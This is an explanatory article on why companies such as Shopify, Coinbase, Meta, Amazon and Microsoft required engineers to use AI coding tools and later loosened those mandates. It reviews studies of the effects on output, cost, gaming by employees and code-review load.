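# Corporate AI mandates in software development and why companies roll them back

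## What is an AI mandate, and what counts as a rollback?

An AI mandate is a demand from a company's management that staff use artificial-intelligence tools, or that they reach a productivity goal with them. It need not carry a penalty. From 2025 many companies made such demands, most often of software engineers. A rollback is any later change to an AI-use policy that withdraws, loosens or restricts what management ordered. Several of these companies made such changes in 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, uses "mandate" loosely, for everything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption, and journalists use "rollback" at least as loosely.

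### One engineer's day

Ines, a hypothetical engineer, looks after the payment page of an online shop. A customer complains that discount codes fail. Ines describes the fault in two sentences to a coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. The agent searches the shop's code, edits a file, runs the tests, finds that one fails and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot CLI are examples of coding agents.

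Suppliers measure the work in tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Ines typed perhaps thirty words, but the count also includes the many files the agent read and its several attempts at the task. *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (2026), a Chinese column from DoNews on Uber's AI bill, reports that a casual instruction to an agent often uses several hundred thousand tokens. Uber caps an interactive session at 400,000, according to Mills's *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). That is roughly 300,000 words, or several novels.

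By eleven the agent has a fix, but Ines cannot release it directly. She opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual steps. The engineer works on a separate branch of the code, saves the changes there and asks to merge them into the main version. Colleagues comment line by line while automated checks test the change, and somebody merges it once the reviewers approve and the checks pass. The colleagues' part, called code review, takes a second person's time, and an agent that saves Ines time does not by itself shorten the review.

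Throughput is the number of pull requests a developer produces in a given period. Ines produces two that day. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 21 a month in early 2025, before the company introduced its mandate. In the afternoon Ines attends a design meeting and helps a new colleague. Neither adds to her count, and He and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the measure.

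Ines could raise both numbers without helping the shop. She could split the morning's fix into three pull requests, or have the agent summarise the same manual repeatedly. Gaming means raising a measured number without doing more of the work it is meant to represent. Tokenmaxxing is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive. It can be a form of gaming, but some people do it out of enthusiasm.

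### From expectation to dismissal

The mildest mandate is a stated expectation. He and colleagues quote the e-commerce company Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Because this expectation sets no numerical target, a manager can enforce it strictly or ignore it.

A usage target is a set amount of AI use that staff must reach. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. Other employers count tokens or hours on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).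 Amazon set a collective target of more than 80% of its developers using AI tools every week, the Miami Herald reports.

Some companies set targets for output instead of AI usage. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company in He and colleagues' study asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by adopting AI. An engineer could in principle meet that target without using AI.

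A ranking encourages employees to keep increasing their AI use because a colleague can always overtake them, whereas a target of 200 queries lets them stop at 200. Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their AI activity, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use.

Some mandates make AI use a factor in performance reviews and hiring. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would do both. Its memo, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, made AI use "part of" what the company would look for in hiring and evaluate in reviews, but not a strict condition. The most severe penalty is dismissal, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used against engineers who did not adopt the tools, He and colleagues note.

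This order ranks the forms by what an employee formally stands to lose, which may not match the pressure people feel. A usage target with a monthly fine probably puts more pressure on a salesperson than one vague line in an annual review. Companies also combine forms, as Amazon did with its target and its leaderboard.

### Five kinds of rollback

Companies have retreated from these policies in five ways.

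- They drop the requirement. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, gave up AI use as a measure in performance reviews, as Munis (2026), in *'I'm not going to force you'*, reported in April 2026.
- They change the measure or lower it. The medical-device company cut its target from 200 queries to 100. Amazon's engineering leaders, in an October 2026 memo, told engineers that long-term outcomes are a better yardstick than token counts, though they kept the counts in use.
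- They cap spending. A spending cap is an upper limit on what an employee or team may spend on AI tools, such as Uber's $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool.
- They replace one tool with another. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, according to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*.
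- They place new checks on AI-written code, for example by requiring a senior engineer to approve it before anyone merges it. Failures in running software create the pressure for this. Amazon planned to bring engineers together over a run of outages, some of which the Financial Times linked to AI coding tools, though Amazon blamed an employee for one of them.

Abandoning AI differs from a rollback in that the company stops using the tools and puts nothing comparable in their place. A company can make any of the five kinds of rollback while its staff use AI more than before, and Uber is the clearest example. Mills reports that Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and late August 2026, that its total AI spending had been stable since April, and that agents submitted more than 70% of code changes. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*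 (Terkowitz, 2026), the October memo published on Amazon's website, calls usage metrics "deeply flawed" but also predicts that AI will be at the centre of software engineering.

A rollback can give staff more access to AI tools. On November 26, 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent told employees that from January they would work by default with its own model and would have to apply for a quota to use outside ones. Staff filled the internal forum with examples of work the limits would hinder. About a week later, the company apologised and halted the pilot, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Just Apologized to Employees and Scrapped Plans to Restrict External AI* (2026). This is a rollback because Tencent withdrew an AI-use policy, but the policy was a restriction, not a mandate.

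Headlines rarely make these distinctions. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* describes companies that cut pilot projects and licences of doubtful value while moving other AI tools into everyday use; one of its subheadings is "AI pruning, not abandonment". In the headline of NewKerala's *AI Rollback* (2026), 18% of firms "abandon" projects, but that survey figure also includes organisations that only rolled back AI initiatives. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) is about relying less on an outside supplier, though its title sounds like a ban on AI. It helps to ask exactly what the company withdrew and whether its staff still have the tools.

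### Two teams, one month apart

Companies that issue a mandate usually want to know whether it raised output. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show this, because other things change in the same months. The best studies of the subject use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group not yet affected.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent to its North team at the start of May and to its South team at the start of June. These are invented figures for pull requests per developer:

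| Team | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (agent from May) | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| South (agent from June) | 18 | 21 | 24 |

North rose by 6 in May, but South, which had no agent, rose by 3 in the same month, perhaps because a product launch kept everyone busy. Subtracting South's rise from North's gives an estimate of 3 for what the agent added. Comparing only the two teams' May totals would have given 5, which is too high because North already led by 2 in April.

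All of this assumes that North would also have risen by 3 without the agent. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and researchers test it by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier months. But if North got a new team leader in the same week as its agent, the estimated effect of the agent would include the leader's effect too, and this test would not detect it.

The comparison can go wrong in a less obvious way in June. Suppose the launch is over and nothing else has changed. South gains 3 pull requests in its first month with the agent, the same as North gained from it. North gains another 2 because its developers are still getting better with the tool. Using North as the comparison for South then gives 3 minus 2, which suggests that the agent added only one pull request. Comparing only with people who have not started using the agent avoids this error, and He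 and colleagues checked their main estimate with two methods that compare this way.

The method also needs a group that the policy has not reached, and a mandate that covers the whole company on one day leaves none. He and colleagues therefore treat the mandate as a trigger and measure how each developer's throughput changed after that developer began to use AI, rather than estimating the effect of the mandate itself. Gong and colleagues had a comparison group because headquarters at the medical-device company announced the lower target in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took it as only a guideline. Nineteen branches switched in July 2025, others followed later, and fifteen were still enforcing 200 queries in December.

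### How far to trust the evidence

Usage logs are the strongest evidence of what staff did. Gong and colleagues had the full text and time of every query, so they could separate questions about work from questions that employees sent to fill a quota, which a count alone would not show. He and colleagues took each developer's first use of AI from the tools' own records rather than from memory. But such logs come from very few companies. Both firms in these studies are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the setting. The software company also paid for AI tools without limit, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

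A company memo is good evidence of official policy and its date. It is weaker evidence of practice. The fifteen branches that kept the old target show how far practice can differ from policy. A memo is weaker still as evidence of motive, particularly when the company publishes it itself. Amazon, for example, sells AI services, and Terkowitz introduces the memo to engineers as a possible model for Amazon's customers.

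Press reports that rely on unnamed staff often supply a motive that the memo leaves out. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that Microsoft's official reason for cancelling the licences was consolidation, while unnamed sources pointed to savings at the end of the financial year. Both may be true, and an outsider has no way to weigh them. Such reports can establish that something happened, especially when several outlets find it independently, but many articles on these cases repeat one original report, as Angelo's account of the Microsoft licences repeats The Verge's. They also can't establish how common a practice is, a point Gong and colleagues make about gaming that applies equally to rollbacks.

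Surveys are the only one of these sources that covers many companies, but for most purposes they are the weakest. Their results depend on the wording, as the merged category "abandoned or rolled back" shows, and respondents report impressions, which can be too favorable to AI tools. Early studies of code-completion tools cited by He and colleagues found modest or no measurable effects, although the developers thought well of the tools. Surveys are therefore more useful for learning what managers believe, or plain facts such as whether their company has a policy, than for judging whether the policy worked.

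## Which companies have required AI use, and how?

The best-documented mandates come from Shopify, Microsoft, Coinbase, Meta and Amazon, and date from March 2025 to the following winter. At first executives mostly told staff what they expected. By 2026 several of these companies were also tracking how much AI each person used, and Meta was grading staff on it.

### Expectations and a deadline, March to August 2025

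Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, sent staff a memo in late March 2025 and posted it on X in April, saying it was already leaking, presumably to people who meant to show it in bad faith. Its title called "reflexive" AI use a "baseline expectation", and the memo made using AI well a "fundamental expectation" of everyone at the company, including non-engineers.

The strongest rule required teams to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before they could get more people or resources (Fortune, 2025). This put pressure on managers, because ignoring AI would weaken their case for a new post. It had no direct consequences for an engineer who ignored AI and requested nothing. Lütke kept the tone friendly. He predicted "really fun discussions and projects", left people to teach themselves and asked them to share what they learned.

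Shopify later began to track AI use, praising heavy users and chastising light ones, according to a 2026 New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. In September, another Gizmodo article quoted the Times in very similar words about Meta, so the two claims may come from a single passage.

Duolingo's memo followed Shopify's within weeks. In June 2025, Julia Liuson, president of the Microsoft division that makes developer tools, including GitHub Copilot, emailed managers that using AI was "no longer optional". *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025), drawing on Business Insider, describes an instruction to include time spent with AI tools in performance reviews. Liuson's own words were less specific. She said AI should be part of a manager's "holistic reflections" on a person's performance and impact, and set no numerical target. Requirements differed between teams, and some were considering a formal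 measure for the next financial year. By 2026 Microsoft had internal dashboards of AI and token use, and one engineer told *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software developers, of wasting tokens to avoid being seen using too few.

Coinbase went furthest, by the account its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave in August 2025 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Coinbase had bought licences for two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, for every engineer, but Armstrong heard that getting everyone started might take quarters. "I mandated it," he said (Fortune, 2025), and he gave engineers until the end of the week. Those who missed the deadline had to explain themselves to him on a Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired others who did not.

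Armstrong's deadline was for getting started with AI tools, and he did not dismiss anyone for using them too little over a year or for getting poor results. An engineer who set up the tools on Friday and then ignored them would presumably have kept the job. Coinbase thus imposed the harshest penalty of the five companies for failing to meet one of the lightest demands. Armstrong also wanted AI to generate 50% of Coinbase's new code by the end of September, up from 33% at the time, according to Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools*.

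### Grades and targets, from November 2025

Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff in a November 2025 memo that the company would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. She said Meta would recognize people who help it reach an "AI-native future" faster and reward exceptional results by a person or a team, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). At an all-company meeting in January 2026, leaders tied ratings and bonuses to evidence of output achieved with AI, the same outlet reported in *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) calls this a first for big tech. Liuson's email came more than seven months earlier, but it let individual managers decide how much weight to give AI use, whereas Meta made AI part of its company-wide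 review system.

Gale's wording was about impact, but managers looked at AI use in practice, according to WIRED. Early in 2026 Meta began requiring engineers to work with AI tools and added token use and AI-assisted coding to the hundreds of measures in its performance system. That detail comes from The Information, as reported in a Chinese article (龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准*).

About two dozen employees whom Meta laid off in May 2026 sued in July, arguing that the company had broken US anti-discrimination law. They say that AI use was linked to labels such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled", and that people on health or family leave had no chance to build up use. Meta denies the allegations, and its spokesperson told WIRED that the labels never played a part in evaluation. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report that Meta's new review guidance replaced references to the "AI Native" designation.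 Whatever the court decides, the complaint identifies a real weakness of usage counts. Someone who is away for three months will have a lower total unless somebody corrects it, whereas a manager judging the quality of their work can allow for the absence.

Amazon demanded that its developers use AI and that they use Amazon's own AI tools. It set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding tasks each week, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November 2025 memo telling engineers that the company would keep supporting the tools they already had but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". Amazon had released Kiro, its own coding assistant, that July.

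An engineer who doesn't use AI does not violate a collective target, but the target still affects individuals through managers, who need to raise their team's figure and can ask why someone's use is low. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Amazon staff complained to the Guardian of surveillance, and that one developer said she was expected to use Kiro even though it often produced flawed code.

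### Why managers chose compulsion

Managers have most openly cited slow adoption as their reason for requiring AI use. Armstrong acted because he did not want to wait several quarters for staff to adopt AI. According to Gong and colleagues, staff with free access to AI hold back because they prefer established routines, are reluctant to spend time learning, or fear that showing what AI can do will put their own jobs at risk. The first two reasons support an economic case for pushing staff to use AI. Learning takes effort now and the benefit comes later, so people who would gain from the tool may never start.

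That argument supports a short push, but not a permanent quota once engineers have learned the tool. Armstrong's one-week deadline fits it better than Amazon's standing weekly target.

Requiring engineers to use AI doesn't ease their fear of losing their jobs, and some of these companies added to it. Shopify's hiring rule treats AI as the alternative to a new colleague. Coinbase cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports Armstrong saying that AI now lets engineers ship work in days. An engineer who has read the memos and seen the layoffs might reasonably do only the minimum required.

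Executives also feared falling behind. In an October 2026 memo, Amazon urged engineers to embrace the change "or we risk being left behind" and said that teams and individuals who were not adopting AI were already behind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said publicly that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang has a financial interest in heavy token use.

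Money already spent probably mattered too. Coinbase had bought a licence for every engineer before Armstrong set his deadline, and an unused licence is a visible waste. Amazon and Microsoft had a further interest because they sell coding tools. Amazon told engineers in a November memo that their feedback would improve the products, so its staff were also testing them. Customers also notice what a seller's own engineers use. According to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, an Amazon employee objected to the company's restrictions on Claude Code, which Amazon's cloud business sells, because customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

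Promises to investors are a plausible motive but a harder one to document. As chief executive of a listed company, Armstrong had a reason to make sure staff reached the 50% goal he had stated publicly. The link between this pressure and the dismissals is only an inference.

None of these motives explains why so many companies ended up counting tokens and weekly users, when few people think these counts measure anything of value in themselves. Terkowitz gives the most candid explanation, which is that the results that matter arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends, so Amazon sometimes relied instead on inputs such as token use, or on counts of code changes. The memo's defense of these measures is that they "correlate well" with results, as the teams that embraced AI most deliver more. This is weaker support than it sounds, because strong teams may adopt new tools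 sooner. The correlation would then appear even if the tools added nothing, and forcing a weak team to use more tokens would not make it a stronger team.

### How many workers face a demand?

Nobody has a good figure for how many companies require AI use. The 2026 surveys that come closest asked about guidelines or a say in decisions, not about requirements, targets or monitoring.

In June, *Using AI at work* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which six in ten respondents said that their employer had no AI guidelines or that they did not know of any. About four in ten therefore knew of guidelines, but many guidelines only set limits, such as what data staff may paste into a chatbot, so the share of respondents under an enforced mandate was probably well below 40%. It could still exceed 40%, since a manager can set a usage target without a written policy.

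Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future found that more than half of employees have less say than they want over the adoption of new technology at work. The finding covers all technology, not just AI, and doesn't measure how many employees are required to use a tool. An employer can adopt a tool without consulting workers and still make its use optional.

Employees can also feel pressure to use AI where no rule requires it. In *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, Hale (2026) reported in November that employees feel pushed to use AI even where it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. If this is common, it is another reason to distrust employees' own reports of gains from AI, especially at companies with a mandate.

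The five companies are technology firms with large engineering staffs, and two of them sell the AI tools being mandated, so they are a poor guide to the typical employer. They show what forms a mandate can take and how managers enforce it, but very little about how many people work under one.

### The argument that mandates backfire

In November 2026 the Washington Post published "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire", which Slashdot quotes at length. Its main source is Arvind Karunakaran, who teaches management science at Stanford University. According to research he co-authored, requiring AI tools may raise productivity in the short term, but over the medium and long term employees tend to feel devalued, lose interest, and then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking. Karunakaran said, "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value."

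A manager who judges the company's policy after one quarter would see the rise and miss the disengagement that follows.

The Post connects this with the 2026 AI Index, an annual report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which found that a third of surveyed organisations expected AI-related staff reductions in the coming year. Karunakaran argues that when job cuts are expected, employees told to use AI, or to work faster with it, ask what they get out of it. He recommends presenting the tools as a way to build skills and a career, and letting staff experiment and share what works. The Gallup finding on employees' lack of a say supports that advice, but it doesn't show that consulting them would raise use.

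It is less clear how far the Stanford research applies to mandates themselves. Stanford HAI's own article, *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, is subtitled "Stop Selling It as a Productivity Tool", and Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026) summarises the lesson as a warning against focusing on productivity gains or gameplay. Both are about how employers present AI, which is separate from whether they require it. Shopify's memo, for example, made AI use compulsory but also did some of what Karunakaran recommends by including self-directed learning and shared discoveries. The warning about gameplay counts against Meta, which tried to turn adoption into a game in 2025.

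Two Harvard professors interviewed by Dunham (2026) in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* distinguish compliance from adoption. Usage logs record compliance well, but they don't establish whether employees have changed how they work. Mandates that rely on logs leave managers to judge that.

### What was still in force in late 2026

Of the five companies, only Meta had clearly withdrawn its demand.

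| Company | Position in late 2026 | Change since the first mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Expectation stands | Tighter, if reports of tracking are right |
| Microsoft | AI push continues | Each department now has a token budget |
| Coinbase | AI push continues | No known withdrawal |
| Amazon | Weekly usage target stands | Wider choice of tools, and room to explain non-use |
| Meta | AI use no longer counts in reviews | Withdrawn from reviews |

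Meta changed course in early September, when executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan told engineers that the company would not judge their work by token use or AI adoption dashboards, according to 龙. Under the new guidance, results "can be supported by AI or other means". Some employees told WIRED that the change was subtle but welcome, because they no longer felt pushed to use AI where it made no sense. By then, the change carried less risk for Meta, because AI agents were assisting with 93% of its code changes and a requirement has little effect when nearly everyone already complies. Employees still believed that management wanted to see them use AI well.

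Amazon still had its 80% target in late October, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), along with a newer measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. But during 2026 Amazon relaxed the Kiro rule and let its developers use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. By then, the company said, 83% of engineers were using Kiro. If they used it every week, Amazon had already met its target with its own product.

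The October memo also made an exception for engineers whose work does not benefit from current tools. They should document why and take it to a manager. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo as calling this "a finding, not a failing". Engineers still have to justify going without AI, much as a Shopify team has to justify hiring. Managers are to find out why the lowest tenth of AI users use it so little, and whether the output of the highest tenth has grown to match their use. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions. It does call them appropriate for engineers to use in thinking about their careers, so a cautious engineer would probably act as if they count.

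Microsoft's executives now worry about excessive AI use. Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, told staff in August that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" (Moore, 2026). Departments have had token budgets since July, and employees can see their own spending. Parikh also said Microsoft was not slowing its move to become an "AI-first" company, according to IT之家's *微软为内部“AI热”降温* (2026), a Chinese report on his email. A Microsoft engineer in late 2026 could thus face pressure both to use AI and to limit that use.

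In September 2026, Shopify CEO Lütke complained that staff were throwing "slop grenades" at one another, meaning AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to clean up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*). He criticised how staff used AI but did not drop the expectation that they use it.

While Meta was taking AI out of its reviews, other companies were still adding it to theirs. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that managers at Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, now factor AI into performance reviews, and that about half of employees have set themselves "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents. Tim Seamans, who leads Mimecast's AI work, told Stoller that the company rewards only the value people create, not how much they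 use AI or how much time it saves them. But AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's use and token efficiency, and Seamans expects people who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" to drift towards a rating below expectations.

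## Do use and output last after a mandate?

Companies that mandate AI expect their staff to keep using it and to produce more. The fullest test of this at a single company is a study by He and colleagues, published in July 2026 and revised in early December. At the software company they studied, output per developer doubled within ten months of the mandate and had not fallen back by the end of their records. By contrast, several of the same researchers found in 2025 that a large jump in speed in open-source projects disappeared after two months.

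### A target met in the tenth month

He and colleagues examined whether engineers met the June 2025 target of doubling merged pull requests within a year. They collected the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding automated accounts. Their estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the tools' logs, 451 of these developers started using Claude Code or Cursor, and 113 never did.

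The researchers compared each developer with their own past, which removes any lasting differences in speed between engineers. In their preferred version, they also compared developers with colleagues in the same month. Before they started using AI, future users had not been increasing their output faster than those colleagues.

From January to April 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Turnover doesn't explain the rise, because the 246 developers active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer with idle months included, rose by a factor of 2.31.

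Output across the company changed by only 0.09 log points, a little under 10%, at the mandate date in the summer of 2025. A larger jump would be expected if the order itself had made people produce more. Output changed more when each developer started using AI, and afterwards as their use accumulated.

### Turning log points into multiples

A log point is a unit on a logarithmic scale, where effects that multiply one another can simply be added. To get back to a multiple, raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the figure. Zero log points means no change, and a doubling is 0.69. He and colleagues' simpler model splits the typical developer's change by April 2026 like this:

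| Source of the change | Log points | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | +0.14 | 1.15 |
| Accumulated use since then | +0.45 | 1.57 |
| Anything else that changed for everyone after the mandate | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | +0.54 | 1.72 |

The sum is 0.14 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.54, and e to the power 0.54 is 1.72. The 0.09 at the mandate date came from a model that treated the effect of AI as a single step. When the researchers let the effect grow with use, the estimate at the mandate date was no longer positive.

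The preferred model is more cautious because it gives every calendar month its own baseline. It estimates that starting to use AI adds 0.11 log points to output, or about 12%, and that accumulated use adds roughly 0.27. Together, these raise output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output across the company rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, or by 0.74 log points, so by this estimate each developer's own use of AI accounts for about half of the rise in log points. The other half reached users and non-users alike, mostly in early 2026. In pull requests, 1.46 times the old 21 is about 31, which accounts for ten of the 23 that developers added.

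The 0.09 covers only what changed for everyone at the mandate date, over and above the effect of using AI, so the figures don't show that the mandate hardly mattered. If the mandate persuaded an engineer to open Claude Code for the first time, the resulting gain is counted under "starting to use AI". Many more developers did start after June 2025, and nobody can say how many would have done so without the mandate.

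### Did the gain last?

The increase in output lasted for as long as the researchers could follow it. Measured against colleagues in the same month, developers' output was 1.32 times its earlier level three months after first use, 1.27 times after six months and 1.41 times after nine. The increase did not grow steadily, which seems to contradict the finding that output kept growing with accumulated use.

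The explanation is that accumulated use counts the lines of code a developer has written with AI, whereas the monthly figures count only time. When He and colleagues replaced lines with months since first use, months did not predict output. Developers who try the tool once a fortnight don't get better at it just because months pass. The top quarter of users roughly tripled their output in the first month and stayed at that level through the ninth. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

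That comparison overstates the tools' effect to some degree, because engineers who ship a lot of code have more occasions to use AI. The heavy users' output also varied widely before they started using AI, which makes their curve harder to trust. He et al. describe the link between accumulated use and output as an association and put more weight on its direction than its size. Other models put the total gain at 1.40 to 1.59 times.

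Staff at this company kept using AI, as the mandate required. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Light use brought no measurable gain, however, so a mandate that only requires staff to log in every week may not bring one either.

### What an extra pull request cost

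Dividing April's $856 by the 23 extra pull requests gives about $37 each, which looks cheap next to an engineer's salary. That figure leaves out the time engineers spent writing, prompting and reviewing, and the company's spending on Cursor, which the records do not show in dollars. If AI accounts for only ten of the 23 extra pull requests, rather than all of them, the figure is nearer $86.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on tools per developer also rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their starting level, so the company's tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of the increase probably paid for the heavy use that brought the large gains. The study cannot separate useful spending from waste, since the company set no limit and had little reason to check.

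He and colleagues also checked whether developers had reached the target by splitting their work into more pull requests, and found that pull requests had grown instead. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total.

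The researchers also sorted the pull requests by type, mostly from their titles. By April 2026 the gain was 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times overall, so routine chores did not inflate the count. This check is weaker than the one on size, because AI tools write tidier titles than people, which makes their pull requests easier to sort. More bug fixes could also mean more bugs. Together, the checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't show whether the extra code was worth having. AI tools can write long-winded code, which would make pull requests bigger without making them more useful.

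### Who gained and who did not

First use of AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the next grade up, but the differences between these grades were not statistically significant. Managers' output rose most, by 86%, probably because AI let people who had almost stopped writing code contribute some again.

The age of the code mattered more. First use raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) that the company had created since 2022, and by 12% in older ones, a gain small enough to be chance. He and his colleagues point out that the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But the pattern fits a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on mature open-source code. A bank or an insurer whose engineers mostly maintain systems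 from before 2022 should expect a gain closer to 12% than 44%.

### The reviewers' side

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

The company coped by having people review less of the code. Before the mandate, 89% of pull requests got at least one human review, and by the end 68% did. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a colleague commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a colleague approved without commenting stayed near half.

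Written review also got slower. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the 90th-percentile time from start to finish rose from 63 hours before the surge to as many as 114 at the peak, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company-wide delay fell again only because fewer changes went through written review.

None of this had raised the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, which fell slightly. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, those who submitted AI-labelled changes were no more likely than others to need a bug fix soon afterwards. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about slower damage. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. If the gain eventually runs out, the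 loss of careful reading is a likely reason, and ten months may be too soon to see the effect.

### Two stricter methods

The largest doubt about the 1.46 concerns the comparison group, because the preferred model still uses early starters as a yardstick for later ones. The two methods that avoid this give weaker results. One, the imputation method, predicts what each developer would have done without AI. The other, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, compares each group of starters with those still waiting. All four estimates below treat starting to use AI as one step up in output:

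| Method | Log points | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | +0.354 | +42% |
| With a baseline for each month | +0.201 | +22% |
| Imputation | +0.132 | +14% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +0.162 | +18% |

The results in the two lower rows are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The effect estimated by the imputation method also does not fade, staying at around 1.2 times, but from six months onwards the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

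He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the gain. By early 2026 almost everyone had started using AI, and the few left for comparison were producing more too, so the methods treat the shared increase as a time trend. Some of these supposed non-users were probably using AI. Of the 113 developers with no trace in the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label, and counting them as users raises the basic estimate from 0.354 to 0.410.

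The argument is reasonable, but the shared rise could also have come from something other than AI, such as a target whose deadline was two months away. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied company output by between 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. The lower figure assumes that their preferred model is right; the imputation method puts it at about 1.2. Output rose under every method, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

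### A favourable case

This company had most of what could make a mandate succeed. Besides its unlimited tool budget, it had many new repositories, was enthusiastic about AI before it set the target, and gave its engineers a year. It was also willing to rebuild code review around AI and, late in the period, to approve some changes automatically. A company that kept two human reviewers on every change would have run out of review capacity much earlier.

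The budget may matter most for companies that now cap spending. The average of $856 a month would fit under Uber's limit of $1,500 per tool, but a cap that most engineers never reach could still restrict the heavy users, the quarter of engineers who account for most of the increase.

### The projects where the gain disappeared

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied what happened to open-source projects on GitHub after they adopted Cursor. They used the date a project first added a Cursor settings file, which guides the AI, as its approximate adoption date. They found 806 projects with such a file, most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 projects that never adopted it. The matched projects used the same programming language and had activity over the previous six months that made them about equally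 likely to adopt Cursor. The researchers then compared the two groups month by month until August 2025.

In the first month, projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 55% that month and by about 15% the next. After two months, both lines added and commits were back to normal. Averaged over the whole period, lines added were up by 29% and commits by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

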